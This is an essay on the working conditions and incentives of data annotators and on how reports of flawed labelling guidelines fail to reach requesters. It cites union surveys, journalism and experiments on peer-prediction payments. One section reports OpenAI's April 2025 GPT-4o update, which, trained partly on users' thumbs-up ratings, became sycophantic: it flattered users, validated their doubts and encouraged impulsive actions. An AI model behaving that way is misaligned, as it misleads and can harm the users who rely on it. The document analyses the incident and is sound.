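Annotators who are paid per item earn less when they stop to think. At 50 cents for a three-minute task, an annotator earns $10 an hour. If a confusing item takes nine minutes because she has to check a 140-page guideline, she earns $3.33 an hour for that item, and if it expires before she finishes, she earns nothing for it. She earns more by entering a plausible label and moving on. The requester then receives a quick, confident-looking answer to a question that the guideline didn't settle.

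Reporting the flaw costs even more, because five unpaid minutes spent describing it are worth 83 cents at this rate. Suppose the flaw will cost each of 200 annotators one rejected 50-cent task. Fixing it would save them $100 altogether and give the requester better data, but the annotator who reports it saves only her own 50 cents. She would lose 33 cents even if she were certain that the requester would act. If she thinks there is a one in four chance of that, her expected saving is only about 13 cents. Each annotator would therefore prefer that someone else report the flaw, even though they would be better off as a group if any one of them did.

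Reporting a flaw makes more financial sense for an annotator who expects to run into it repeatedly. If the flaw will cost her the pay for ten tasks, or $5, a report is worth making if it has better than about a one in six chance of success. This is one reason to expect more reports from annotators on long projects than from those who stay only briefly, though they would also need to believe that complaining is safe.

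Hourly pay often covers only time spent on tasks, so an annotator may earn nothing for the time she spends writing about a flawed guideline. Many remote workers in Europe and the United States who train chatbots get no pay for training, meetings or discussions with managers, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. TIME reported on a study of 250 workers on five platforms who spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking tests. Counting those hours, they earned an average of $2.15 an hour. People who already work unpaid for a quarter of their time are unlikely to volunteer more of it to improve someone else's guideline.

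### What annotators report about these controls

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) gives the fullest account of these controls in the United States. For the report, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour.

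For 69% of respondents, the employer set an average estimated time for each task. More than half of them thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because of the limit, and 33% did so every week. If the skipped tasks are mainly the long and awkward ones, the finished data will contain too few of them. Google used to tell raters to pass on specialised answers they didn't fully understand. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to judge the parts they did understand.

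Under some of the time rules described in the interviews, annotators could work without pay. One worker who checked YouTube videos for rule-breaking said that a three-hour video might come with five minutes' pay. She could watch longer, but the extra time was unpaid. A former worker for Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. On another Outlier project, annotators had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and weren't paid for that time if they failed.

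That last arrangement pays annotators only when the system fails, although the project also needs to know when it resists an attack. An annotator who is running out of time and hasn't yet produced a failure has a strong incentive to describe a borderline reply as one. The worker complained only about the pressure and the lost pay, so there is no evidence that anyone did this, but it would be surprising if nobody had.

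Asked about the measures that decided whether they kept their jobs, only 14% of respondents called them completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A worker in Texas said she had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of AI answers she saw each day. A business specialist on Outlier said that someone without business expertise had marked down his answer. He said managers told people to raise their average by producing more good work instead of dealing properly with their appeals. This may well cost less than hearing appeals, but it also means that a flaw in the reviewer's instructions can go uncorrected no matter how many workers correctly object.

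AWU-CWA and TechEquity give the share of workers who had been suspended as 31%, but also call it "nearly a quarter". Of those suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform never explained its suspensions, on the grounds that explanations would help scammers. An annotator who doesn't know which answer caused a suspension can only become more cautious about all of them.

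These figures don't describe American annotators in general. The organisers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and the union had an interest in the result. The testimony is better evidence of the rules people worked under, such as tasks that expire unpaid, than of the effects of those rules. One fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. He may be right, but the survey didn't compare labels made under different rules.

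### Rubrics and a golden batch

In *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes taking 20 annotation contracts on five platforms in eight months. On her first project, which paid $52 an hour, she graded a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 and wrote a justification for each grade. Managers told annotators to copy phrases word for word from the scoring guidelines, because original language might confuse the model.

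Requiring annotators to write justifications in the guideline's phrases keeps the wording uniform, which makes it easier to learn from. But a justification is also one of the few places where an annotator can show that a rule doesn't fit. If a reply is cold and evasive, and the guideline has a phrase for "cold" but none for "evasive", the requester will read only that it was cold. Anyone searching the justifications for gaps in the guideline would miss this one.

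Fowler later described the sounds and events in videos and marked when they occurred. Unseen reviewers graded this work from 1 to 5, and most people scored about 2. Managers threatened to remove those who consistently scored lower. They promised a "golden batch" of tasks to annotators who consistently scored 5 and finished well under the recommended time. (Here "golden" meant a reward, not items with preset answers.) Corrections included changing "red" to "maroon" and "grunt" to "grunting". Fowler called the scoring rubric "a vague and moving set of goalposts".

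Linda, a colleague in her sixties, studied the task whenever she got a 1 and looked again at the tasks that earned her a 5. This is probably the best way to succeed on such a project. But it improves the data only if labelling a shirt as maroon helps a model, and Linda couldn't learn that from her scores.

In an extract published by Longreads, Fowler writes that she was "hired and fired" on seven projects between February and April 2026, usually without an explanation. Mercor told her it gives workers as much notice as possible when projects change. Her essay is one person's account, with a good deal of anger and comic exaggeration, but it matches the survey on unclear scoring and sudden removal. Both problems would discourage an annotator from giving an answer she'd have to defend.

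### What an experiment measured

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly assigned 307 annotators to label images under clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard. Within each group, some people received only the basic £4.50, and others could also earn a £3 bonus for accuracy.

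Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with standards. The bonus raised accuracy by 3%. Annotators with both rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%, and the slowest, at 3.4 seconds an image. That was 32% longer than annotators with standards and no bonus took. Laux and colleagues found that rules were a cheaper way to raise accuracy than the bonus, even allowing for the extra time. Annotators with rules also reported trouble labelling 22% fewer images.

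This is good evidence that requesters should spend money on the guideline before incentives. It also counts against the view that pay strongly affects labels, because the chance of a 67% increase in pay hardly changed them.

But the bonus rewarded effort, and people who are already trying may not be able to get many more images right, whereas changing an answer from A to B takes no effort. An annotator might also care much more about losing her only job than about winning £3. Laux and colleagues measured accuracy against an answer key, so they couldn't distinguish an annotator who improved from one who got better at predicting the key. To do that, they would have needed some keys they knew to be wrong.

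There is good evidence that some controls penalise honest minority answers, and annotators describe feeling the effects. It is not known how many labels change as a result.

### Why requesters keep the checks

Requesters have good reasons to check annotators' work. Annotators get tired, some click at random, and a few try to do harm. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the models. A company that paid for every submission would pay this person the same as everyone else for labels that make its models worse.

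Undisclosed use of chatbots is a newer problem. In September 2026, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another shared what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor admitted using AI, saying they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

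The requester is paying for human judgment, even if dismissal seems harsh for a boost. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, a chatbot's preferences in a dataset of human preferences are an identity problem, even when the individual answers look sensible. Agreement won't reveal the problem either, because two annotators who paste the same item into the same chatbot will usually agree, and they may look better than two who struggled with it separately. If the guideline is ambiguous, the chatbot's answers will probably follow the same reading for both annotators, and the requester will lose the disagreement that might have exposed the flaw.

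Catching chatbot use also takes judgment. An OpenAI document told reviewers not to trust detection software and to consider the overall pattern of someone's work rather than a single clue. The signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation and finishing very quickly. Honest people could show these signs too. Fowler's managers wanted copied phrases on one project and fast work on another, and an annotator who supplied both would look a lot like someone using a chatbot.

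Even fairly accurate reviewers would make many mistakes on a large project. Suppose 500 of 10,000 annotators use chatbots, and reviewers catch 90% of them while wrongly accusing 2% of the rest. They would remove 450 offenders and 190 innocent people. Since reviewers may not explain their suspicions, those 190 would struggle to defend themselves. Cox doesn't report the real error rate.

Requesters also need consistency. Mercor's *How Does Consistency Impact AI Model Training* argues that contradictory labels give a model a garbled signal, and that collecting more of them produces "a more confident wrong one". This goes too far as a general claim, because random contradictions tend to cancel out in a large enough dataset. Mercor also has an interest in selling careful labels. Still, an image model needs one policy on reflected shirts, even if annotators on both sides have a point.

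### Paying for honest answers without a key

Economists have tried to design payments that reward honesty when nobody has the right answers. The best-known approach is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It pays an annotator according to how well her answer predicts another annotator's, after allowing for how common each answer is.

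A simple version from later work shows why that allowance matters. Suppose annotators call 20% of comments hateful and 80% harmless. An annotator who finds a comment hateful thinks there is a 40% chance that a randomly chosen colleague will too. If she earned a flat fee for matching the colleague, she would earn more on average by answering "harmless", which has a 60% chance of matching. So the requester pays more for matches on rare answers, giving 1/0.2 = 5 points for a match on "hateful" and 1/0.8 = 1.25 points for a match on "harmless". Her honest answer then earns more on average, as the first two rows show.

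| What the annotator thinks | Chance that a colleague answers "hateful" | Expected points for "hateful" | Expected points for "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comment is hateful | 40% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| The comment is harmless | 15% | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| It is a coded insult that few colleagues will recognise | 5% | 0.25 | 1.19 |

The last row shows an annotator who has noticed something the others missed. Peer prediction assumes that finding a comment hateful makes her expect more "hateful" answers from her colleagues. But she knows why they will choose the wrong label, and the scheme pays her nearly five times as much for choosing it too as for giving the right one.

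Annotators can also cheat the scheme together. If they all answered "hateful" to everything, each would earn 5 points an item, compared with an average of 1.25 for honest work, until the requester noticed and recalculated the frequencies. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested peer prediction in an online game, and participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Most participants were truthful when the experimenters didn't use peer prediction.

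The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), works better when a minority of annotators knows more than the rest. Each annotator gives her own answer and estimates what share of the others will choose each option. She earns points for accurate estimates and for choosing an answer that is more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

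Suppose that 30% of annotators recognise the coded insult and answer "hateful", but annotators predicted, on average, that only 10% would. "Hateful" then scores ln(0.30/0.10), or about +1.10, and "harmless" scores ln(0.70/0.90), or about −0.25. The minority's answer scores higher because people who recognised the insult expected many colleagues to miss it, while those who missed it didn't know there was anything to recognise. A majority vote would have recorded the comment as harmless.

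However, the theory works best with many respondents, and most projects have three to five per item. If one annotator out of five answers "hateful", she may be the only one who knows the phrase or the only one who wasn't paying attention, and her answer would get the same score either way. The extra question also takes time, and annotators have to trust a formula that few of them could check.

Neither method helps when everyone shares an error. In the question about dogs, the requester privately wanted wolves included. If every annotator honestly answers "no" for a wolf, their answers all match under peer prediction. Under Prelec's scheme, if they predicted that 95% would answer "no", their unanimous answer is slightly more common than expected and earns a small bonus. Both schemes pay people to state what they believe, and these annotators have done so. An annotator who suspected that the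 question needed a better definition could still only answer yes or no.

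## Why reports of flaws do not reach the guideline's authors

An annotator who thinks a definition needs work can also report the problem. Suppose the annotator whose list of vehicles has no trams gives up a few minutes' pay to ask about it. At the Buenos Aires firm that Miceli and colleagues visited, her question might have to go through four people, from a reviewer up to the client's contact, before it reached someone who could add a category. If each of the four passes on 80% of the questions they get, 41% reach that person, and if each passes on half, 6% do.

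Reviewers need to filter annotators' questions before forwarding any, because the guideline already answers most of them. But a reviewer who doesn't know what the data is for can't easily tell a gap in the guideline from an annotator's misunderstanding.

### Questions that get an answer too soon

If an annotator asks how to label a tram, the reviewer will probably tell her to use "bus". This helps her finish the item, and she can tell her neighbours what to do with trams. If twenty annotators would have asked about trams, the first answer spreads among them and the other nineteen never ask, so the requester loses nineteen chances to hear about the problem. The annotators then label every tram in the dataset as a bus, with perfect agreement.

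Some projects have a formal procedure with much the same effect. In September 2025, The Guardian published Varsha Bansal's interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing firm whose raters assess Google's AI search summaries and answers from its chatbot Gemini. According to the article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), raters who disagreed about an answer held a "consensus meeting". One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing the rating. Casilli told Bansal that people with more motivation or cultural capital tend to sway such groups.

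Annotators who meet to resolve a disagreement may produce a better rating. But if both were careful, they may have disagreed because the guideline doesn't settle the item, and unless one of them writes this down, the only record is a pair of matching scores. Any remaining disagreement usually disappears when the requester merges the labels, as NVIDIA's team did by averaging the three closest scores.

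Raters sometimes asked the model they were rating for help. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, who said managers told people to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, since an hour of independent research would take too long. On OpenAI's projects, by contrast, an annotator could lose the job for using a chatbot. Nobody looking at a rating made with Gemini's help could tell that the rater hadn't known enough to judge the answer alone.

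### Several employers and one guideline

If a team leader passes on a rater's question, it still has to go from one company to another, sometimes more than once. GlobalLogic employs some of Google's raters directly and gets others through at least seven subcontractors, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. In June 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported that about 90 outside contractors were recruiting for this kind of work, many of them competing for contracts with GlobalLogic. A rater may therefore follow Google's guideline and report to GlobalLogic's managers while a third company pays her.

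The intermediary has commercial reasons not to tell a client that its categories are wrong, since this can sound like an excuse for slow work, especially if a rival is promising to do the job without complaint. A worker at one subcontractor remembered a meeting at which the man in charge of the Google rating projects told staff to work faster or lose their jobs, because they didn't have the project yet. Pointing out a gap in the guideline at that meeting would have taken courage. But the annotation supplier that Saeeda and colleagues heard from often revised its clients' guidelines, perhaps because its clients were paying for expertise as well as volume.

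Workers may also have to prove that a problem isn't their fault before anyone looks at it. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, said the client expected her team to prove that the client's own AI tool, not the writers, had caused errors. That meant searching through old versions of each text. She added that the writers had to fix the tool's errors either way. Kirk doesn't label data, but an annotator who blames a guideline for her low score is in a similar position, usually with no old versions to search.

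Official support desks don't always help. A former Outlier worker emailed support about a suspension and got what looked like an automated template. The worker also sent a friendly goodbye to a favourite manager, without asking for anything, and three months later that manager arranged the reinstatement. The problem was with an account, not a guideline, but the case suggests that getting a problem fixed can depend heavily on knowing somebody.

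Annotators on short projects have little time to get to know anyone. Workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and single projects can be much shorter. Fowler went through seven in about three months. If a requester takes six weeks to answer a question, the annotator who asked it may already have left.

### Secrecy about the client and the purpose

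Annotators may have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to discuss the work. The agreement would not normally stop the annotator from telling her team leader about trams, but it makes bypassing him risky, for instance by comparing notes with annotators at another firm on the same project or by showing the guideline to an academic.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that workers need to be able to organise without fear of breaching non-disclosure agreements, but the specific complaint they print is that a worker couldn't describe her job on her résumé. Good evidence that these agreements stop reports of flawed guidelines is hard to find, perhaps partly because of the agreements themselves. *Locating Risk* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of people who design annotation tasks, notes that non-disclosure agreements make it difficult for researchers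 to see how technology companies put their ethical principles into practice.

Secrecy about the purpose of the work hinders reports more directly, because an annotator who doesn't know what the requester wants can't argue that a rule works against it. One of the GlobalLogic raters said of her work, "We had no idea where it was going". She also said the guidelines changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently.

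### The people who rate Gemini

Complaints about how Google's chatbots are rated began soon after the chatbots appeared. In May 2023, a contract worker for Appen, another of Google's suppliers, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, "faulty" and "dangerous". The same year, Bloomberg reported on documents it had obtained, which set deadlines as short as three minutes and contained instructions it called convoluted (quoted by OSnews). GlobalLogic started that year with 25 "super raters", who were meant to have more expertise than its ordinary raters, and expanded to almost 2,000. One rater who joined in early 2024 had 30 minutes for each task at first. After about six months, she had 15 minutes to read, check and rate around 500 words, and sometimes more.

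In December 2024, TechCrunch reported from internal documents that Google had changed its rule on when raters could skip a prompt. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives both versions. Under the old rule, raters were to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in, for example, coding or maths. The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material for which they hadn't signed a consent form.

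A contractor objected that they had thought "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy" by passing the item to someone better. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

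This is a fair answer only if Google keeps a historian's view on the layout of a chemistry answer separate from her view on the chemistry, instead of combining both in a single overall score. The change also affects what Google can learn about its guideline. Software can count skips, and a subject that many people skip clearly needs different raters. Under the new rule, raters put the same information in a note, which is useful only if somebody reads the notes or has software sort them. Neither Google's statement nor the spokesperson's explanation covers what happens to the notes.

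The rule left raters working on subjects they didn't know. In 2025, a super rater on the West Coast said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle, and had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024 with less than a week of training, was entering information about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she was no expert on it. Managers first told her not to worry about time. Within days they were asking why she was so slow, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". She could hardly have reported the two instructions as a contradiction in the guideline, because the people who gave them would have received the report.

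Another change shows how hard it is to tell a flaw from a decision. In April 2025, raters received a document that in effect let Gemini repeat hate speech or sexually explicit material supplied by the user, as long as it didn't generate any itself. Rachael Sawyer, a rater in Texas, saw this as a loosening of the rules, since the model previously could not use racial slurs at all. Google said its policy on hate speech had not changed. But in December 2024 it had added an exception to its rules on prohibited uses of AI, for cases such as art or education where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A translator or historian might well need a chatbot to repeat such material. Sawyer may still have been right that the new rule went too far, but to argue the point she would have needed to know about the exception, and Bansal notes that raters may not have had that context.

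Some raters thought they could have predicted Google's public embarrassments. Soon after the company launched its AI search summaries in May 2024, one summary recommended putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. Google called such answers edge cases, but a super rater said that people who had been working on the model "weren't really that surprised", because they had seen plenty of strange answers. This is easy to say afterwards, and he didn't claim that anyone had sent a warning. But if he was right, many people knew how unreliable the model was, and Google's managers either hadn't heard this or hadn't given it enough weight. He remembered a strong but temporary emphasis on quality after the incident.

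On 15 September 2025, Bansal reported in WIRED that more than 200 contractors working on Gemini and Google's search summaries had lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and working conditions. The headline of Mind Matters' summary, *Hundreds of Google workers fired after lodging complaints*, links the job losses to the dispute more closely than WIRED's did. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that GlobalLogic raters had alleged retaliation for speaking out. However, workers told Bansal that GlobalLogic had been cutting staff since the start of the year and had about 1,500 raters left, so some of these people might have lost their jobs anyway. GlobalLogic declined to comment, while Google told Bansal that its suppliers employed the raters and that their ratings were "one of many aggregated data points".

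The dispute was about pay and conditions, and there is no evidence that anyone lost a job for criticising a guideline. But fear of dismissal can deter a rater from reporting a flaw even without proof of retaliation. One rater in Texas, who has post-traumatic stress disorder and found some of the material distressing, said she had to keep quiet and carry on because she could be "let go at any moment". The problem seems to persist. Contractors also complained of opaque dismissals in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026), a Business Insider report from June 2026.

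In 2023, with the union's support, people who rated Google's search results won their first pay rise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14. A pay claim is easier to pursue this way than a complaint about a guideline, because every rater has the same interest in it, the figure is easy to explain to a journalist, and nobody has to reveal a confidential document.

### What requesters assume about annotators

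Even when a report reaches the requester, the requester still has to believe it. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 52 American requesters in *The Problems with Proxies*. Of these, 38 wanted labels for research and 14 for commercial products, and nearly all had used Mechanical Turk. Students on a graduate course carried out most of the interviews, between November 2022 and January 2023. They found many of the requesters through their own and their teachers' contacts, so the sample leans towards universities.

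Most of these requesters had only a vague idea of who was doing the work. They spoke of "the general public", and one admitted they had no idea. Another wrote regularly to a few workers on disability benefits and had come to picture the rest the same way, while realising that these were just the ones who got in touch.

Requesters who were unhappy with their labels blamed "bad actors" who cheated or clicked at random for money. Those who were happy praised the data, and in 52 interviews nobody called an individual worker good. A requester who blames workers for bad data will tend to treat a complaint from someone with a low score as an excuse, even though the people who run into a flawed rule are the ones who will have low scores.

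Their checks had the same bias. Several accepted the most common label as correct and rejected work that differed from it. One rejected anyone who was far quicker than his or her own team had been. Rothschild and colleagues point out that someone who draws boxes round objects all day will be quicker than a researcher who has drawn a few for practice.

The requesters put less effort into testing the tasks themselves. Of the 24 who explained how they estimated the time a task would take, 12 guessed, nine asked colleagues in their laboratory to try it, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers. A pilot gives annotators one of their few chances to find a flaw before it affects thousands of labels. One requester did hear about a flaw from workers, though as a joke. They called the requester an "evil genius" because the attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading,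 were so hard to pass.

Some annotators do cheat, but requesters could often tell cheating from a flaw by looking at the wrong answers. Suppose a gold task has four possible labels and 30 annotators get it wrong. If they were clicking at random, about ten would pick each of the three wrong labels. If 27 picked the same wrong label, the cause is much more likely to be the guideline or the answer key, unless they all asked the same chatbot.

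Rothschild and colleagues conclude that requesters should treat annotators as experts on the data. Their interviews are good evidence that many requesters don't, but the researchers didn't ask annotators what they had noticed, so the study can't show how much the requesters were missing.

### What task designers disclose, and whom they ask

Some requesters withhold information on purpose. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 23 people, 16 in industry and seven at universities, who had designed tasks with disturbing content such as hate speech or bullying. The study is about warnings, but the reasons its interviewees gave for saying less also apply to guidelines.

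The interviewees varied widely in how much they disclosed. One listed keywords such as "toxicity" and left workers to draw their own conclusions. Others thought an honest description of the task was enough warning, and a few named likely effects, such as fear or depression. Several worried that a fuller explanation would put people off or influence their answers. One researcher wanted to know people's concerns about a computer system but told them only that the study was collecting opinions about it, because the word "concerns" might have led them to think of some.

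Telling annotators the purpose of a study can bias descriptive annotation, because a volunteer who knows that the study is about sexism in job adverts will probably find more of it. This is a weaker reason to withhold the purpose in prescriptive annotation, where there is no spontaneous reaction to protect. It also only justifies saying less beforehand. Once the labels are in, a requester could explain the purpose and ask whether the categories made sense.

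Some people who set labelling tasks did not want feedback from workers. One had stopped collecting it, believing that workers exaggerated their difficulties simply because there was a box for reporting them. Another thought that comments on a task for one product would be no use for the next. Others changed their minds after reading what workers wrote. One received emails asking for a content warning, and another was shocked when a worker said the material had given him post-traumatic stress disorder.

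A feedback form can also miss the people with the most to report. On one designer's platform, the form appeared at the end of the task, so anyone who gave up early never saw it. Suppose 100 people start a task, 30 leave because they can't make sense of a rule, and seven of the 70 who finish mention the rule on the form. The requester will conclude that the rule troubled 10% of people, when it troubled 37%. Another designer noticed the same gap and adapted a survey tool to show a form when someone tried to leave. A third assumed that people who dropped out were busy or had lost interest.

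### Good reasons to leave a guideline alone

A requester who believes a report may still decide not to act on it, and may be right. Requesters keep annotators at a distance partly for confidentiality. A company testing an unreleased product doesn't want thousands of contractors to know about it, and the items may include private conversations with its customers. But a requester can often explain a rule without revealing the product. For example, "Don't draw boxes too small, because a vehicle will steer by them" reveals very little about whose vehicle it is.

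Consistency is a stronger reason not to change a guideline partway through a project. If a requester changes the definition of "relevant pedestrian" after annotators have labelled 60,000 of 100,000 images, the dataset will contain two definitions, and a model trained on it will learn a mixture. For some purposes, one mediocre rule applied throughout is better than a good rule applied to the last 40%. Changes also hurt annotators. A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about instructions that went through three or four revisions "back to back to back", wasting hundreds of hours of workers' time. Annotators complain both that nobody listens to them and that the guideline keeps changing. A requester who fixed every flaw on the day it was reported would make the second problem worse.

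Requesters could avoid having two definitions in one dataset by relabelling the earlier items, but this can be expensive. At 50 cents a label and three annotators per item, relabelling all 100,000 items would cost $150,000. Usually only some of them need it. If annotators have consistently labelled trams as buses, and 4% of the items have a bus label, the requester can check those for $6,000. If annotators had marked each tram as they labelled it, and there were 500, relabelling them would cost $750. A flaw therefore costs more to fix if the annotators who notice it can't record where it occurs.

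The number of reports is also an obstacle. More than 6,400 people worked on NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*. If each had sent one report a week, and each report had taken five minutes to read, NVIDIA would have needed 13 full-time readers. Most of the reports would have been duplicates or misreadings of the guideline, so somebody between the annotators and the requester has to sort them. The duplicates are worth counting before discarding them, since a question from 300 people is probably about a flaw.

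### A warning that arrived

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, despite a warning from people it had good reason to trust. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

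OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

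Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Experienced staff who knew the company's rules for model behaviour also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were worried about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

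These testers had none of the annotators' disadvantages described above. They worked for the company, they knew what the model was for, and their opinions reached the people who decided on the release. But their complaint that the model seemed "slightly off" was hard to weigh against measured results. OpenAI could have tested a more specific complaint, such as "It agrees with users who are plainly wrong". Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it, so nobody had a figure to support the testers' concern.

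The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and then tested it on users with measures that included those ratings. If people tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, training on their ratings will make it too agreeable, and that fault will raise its test scores. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on what users liked.

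A tester's unease isn't always enough reason to hold back a model. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and if they felt that way about every update, their unease would be of little use. The company has said that it will now treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, which should catch that fault if it returns, but the first evidence of a new fault will again be someone's impression.

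## Channels for reporting flaws during annotation

OpenAI's testers would have been easier to believe if they had pointed to specific answers and explained what was wrong with them. Annotators can do this if their software lets them attach a report to an item. Requesters collect these reports through a feedback channel, which can range from a button marked "unsure" to a chat with the person who wrote the rule.

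### A button for unclear items

The cheapest channel is an extra label for items that an annotator can't settle. It takes her only a second or two to use.

Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe a thorough reporting channel in *UrduMMLU*, a test of AI models' knowledge in Urdu. Some of its questions came from Pakistani exam papers without answers, so 17 annotators worked out the answers. Each question went to two annotators, who could pick one of four answers, mark the question as unsure, or flag it as faulty and add a short note. The guideline gave five grounds for a flag: several right answers, no right answer, an ambiguous question, a missing picture, or a subject outside the test's scope, such as very local trivia. Annotators were to choose "unsure" if about a minute of searching didn't settle the answer.

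The annotators flagged 1,247 of the 17,565 questions (7%) and marked another 243 as unsure. One faulty physics question had lost its superscripts when software read the scanned page, the kind of error that turns 10² into 102, so none of its four answers was still correct.

Software then dropped every question that either annotator had flagged or skipped. This protected the test but didn't address the causes. Somebody could have used the notes to find the exam papers that had lost their superscripts and scan them again. The dashboard highlighted flagged questions for administrators, but Tabassum and colleagues don't report that any flag led to a change in the guideline or the scanning.

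Dropping the flagged questions also made agreement look better. Annotators agreed on 90% of the remaining questions, but only 82% of the original questions got matching answers and no complaints.

Annotators could flag a question for five reasons, all of them faults in the question. Someone who thought the guideline was wrong, for instance about which subjects were too local, had no button for reporting that and would have had to email an administrator. In a survey afterwards, all 17 annotators agreed that the instructions were clear, so perhaps few needed to send such an email.

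Annotators may not know why an item is unclear. *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change*, a 2021 paper on labelling changes in grammar, notes that even experts can't always tell whether a sentence is ambiguous or their own knowledge is incomplete. A list of reasons for being unsure should therefore be short and include "I can't tell why". If an unsure label earns nothing, annotators will guess, and if it earns the full rate with no checks, some will use it to skip difficult items. Paying for unsure labels and checking a sample of them would reduce both problems.

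### Comments and reasons

A comment box, unlike a button, can reveal that two annotators understood a question differently. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, propose borrowing more generally from qualitative coding, in which social scientists tag passages of text, such as interviews, and revise the tags as they read. The people who invent the tags usually apply them too, and they treat a disagreement as something to explain.

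After comparing this method with 101 papers on subjective annotation, Wan and colleagues make five recommendations. Requesters should reward annotators for interpreting the data, let them add their own labels, and ask for the reasons behind each label. They should also ask about annotators' relevant experiences and values, although Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this raises privacy problems. The research team should also try the task itself beforehand and list as many readings as it can.

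Their example uses preference data that Anthropic collected by asking workers to provoke harmful replies from a model and pick the more harmful of two. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. In one item, someone asks what card skimming is. Answer A describes how a thief might steal card details with a device or a camera, and answer B is a neutral one-sentence definition.

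Wan and colleagues imagine three annotators judging which of two texts, A or B, is more harmful. A social worker and a lawyer pick A because it goes into too much detail. A journalist picks B because it contains no warning, whereas A makes clear that skimming is theft. A majority vote would record only A. If the annotators also give their reasons, the requester can see that "harmful" has two meanings here, useful to a thief and lacking a warning, and can ask about each separately or decide which one counts.

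The three annotators are fictional, and nobody has tested whether the five recommendations produce better guidelines or better models. Real annotators may also make up a reason after choosing. If managers require them to copy phrases from the guideline, as they did on Fowler's first project, researchers will learn even less from the comments.

A requester who collects 100,000 explanations probably won't read them all. Reading only those for disputed items would take much less time, but would miss any rule that everyone had misread in the same way. Also reading a random sample from the undisputed items would catch some of these shared misreadings. A language model could group similar comments, though it might group an unusual complaint with common ones that resemble it.

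### Pilots and meetings

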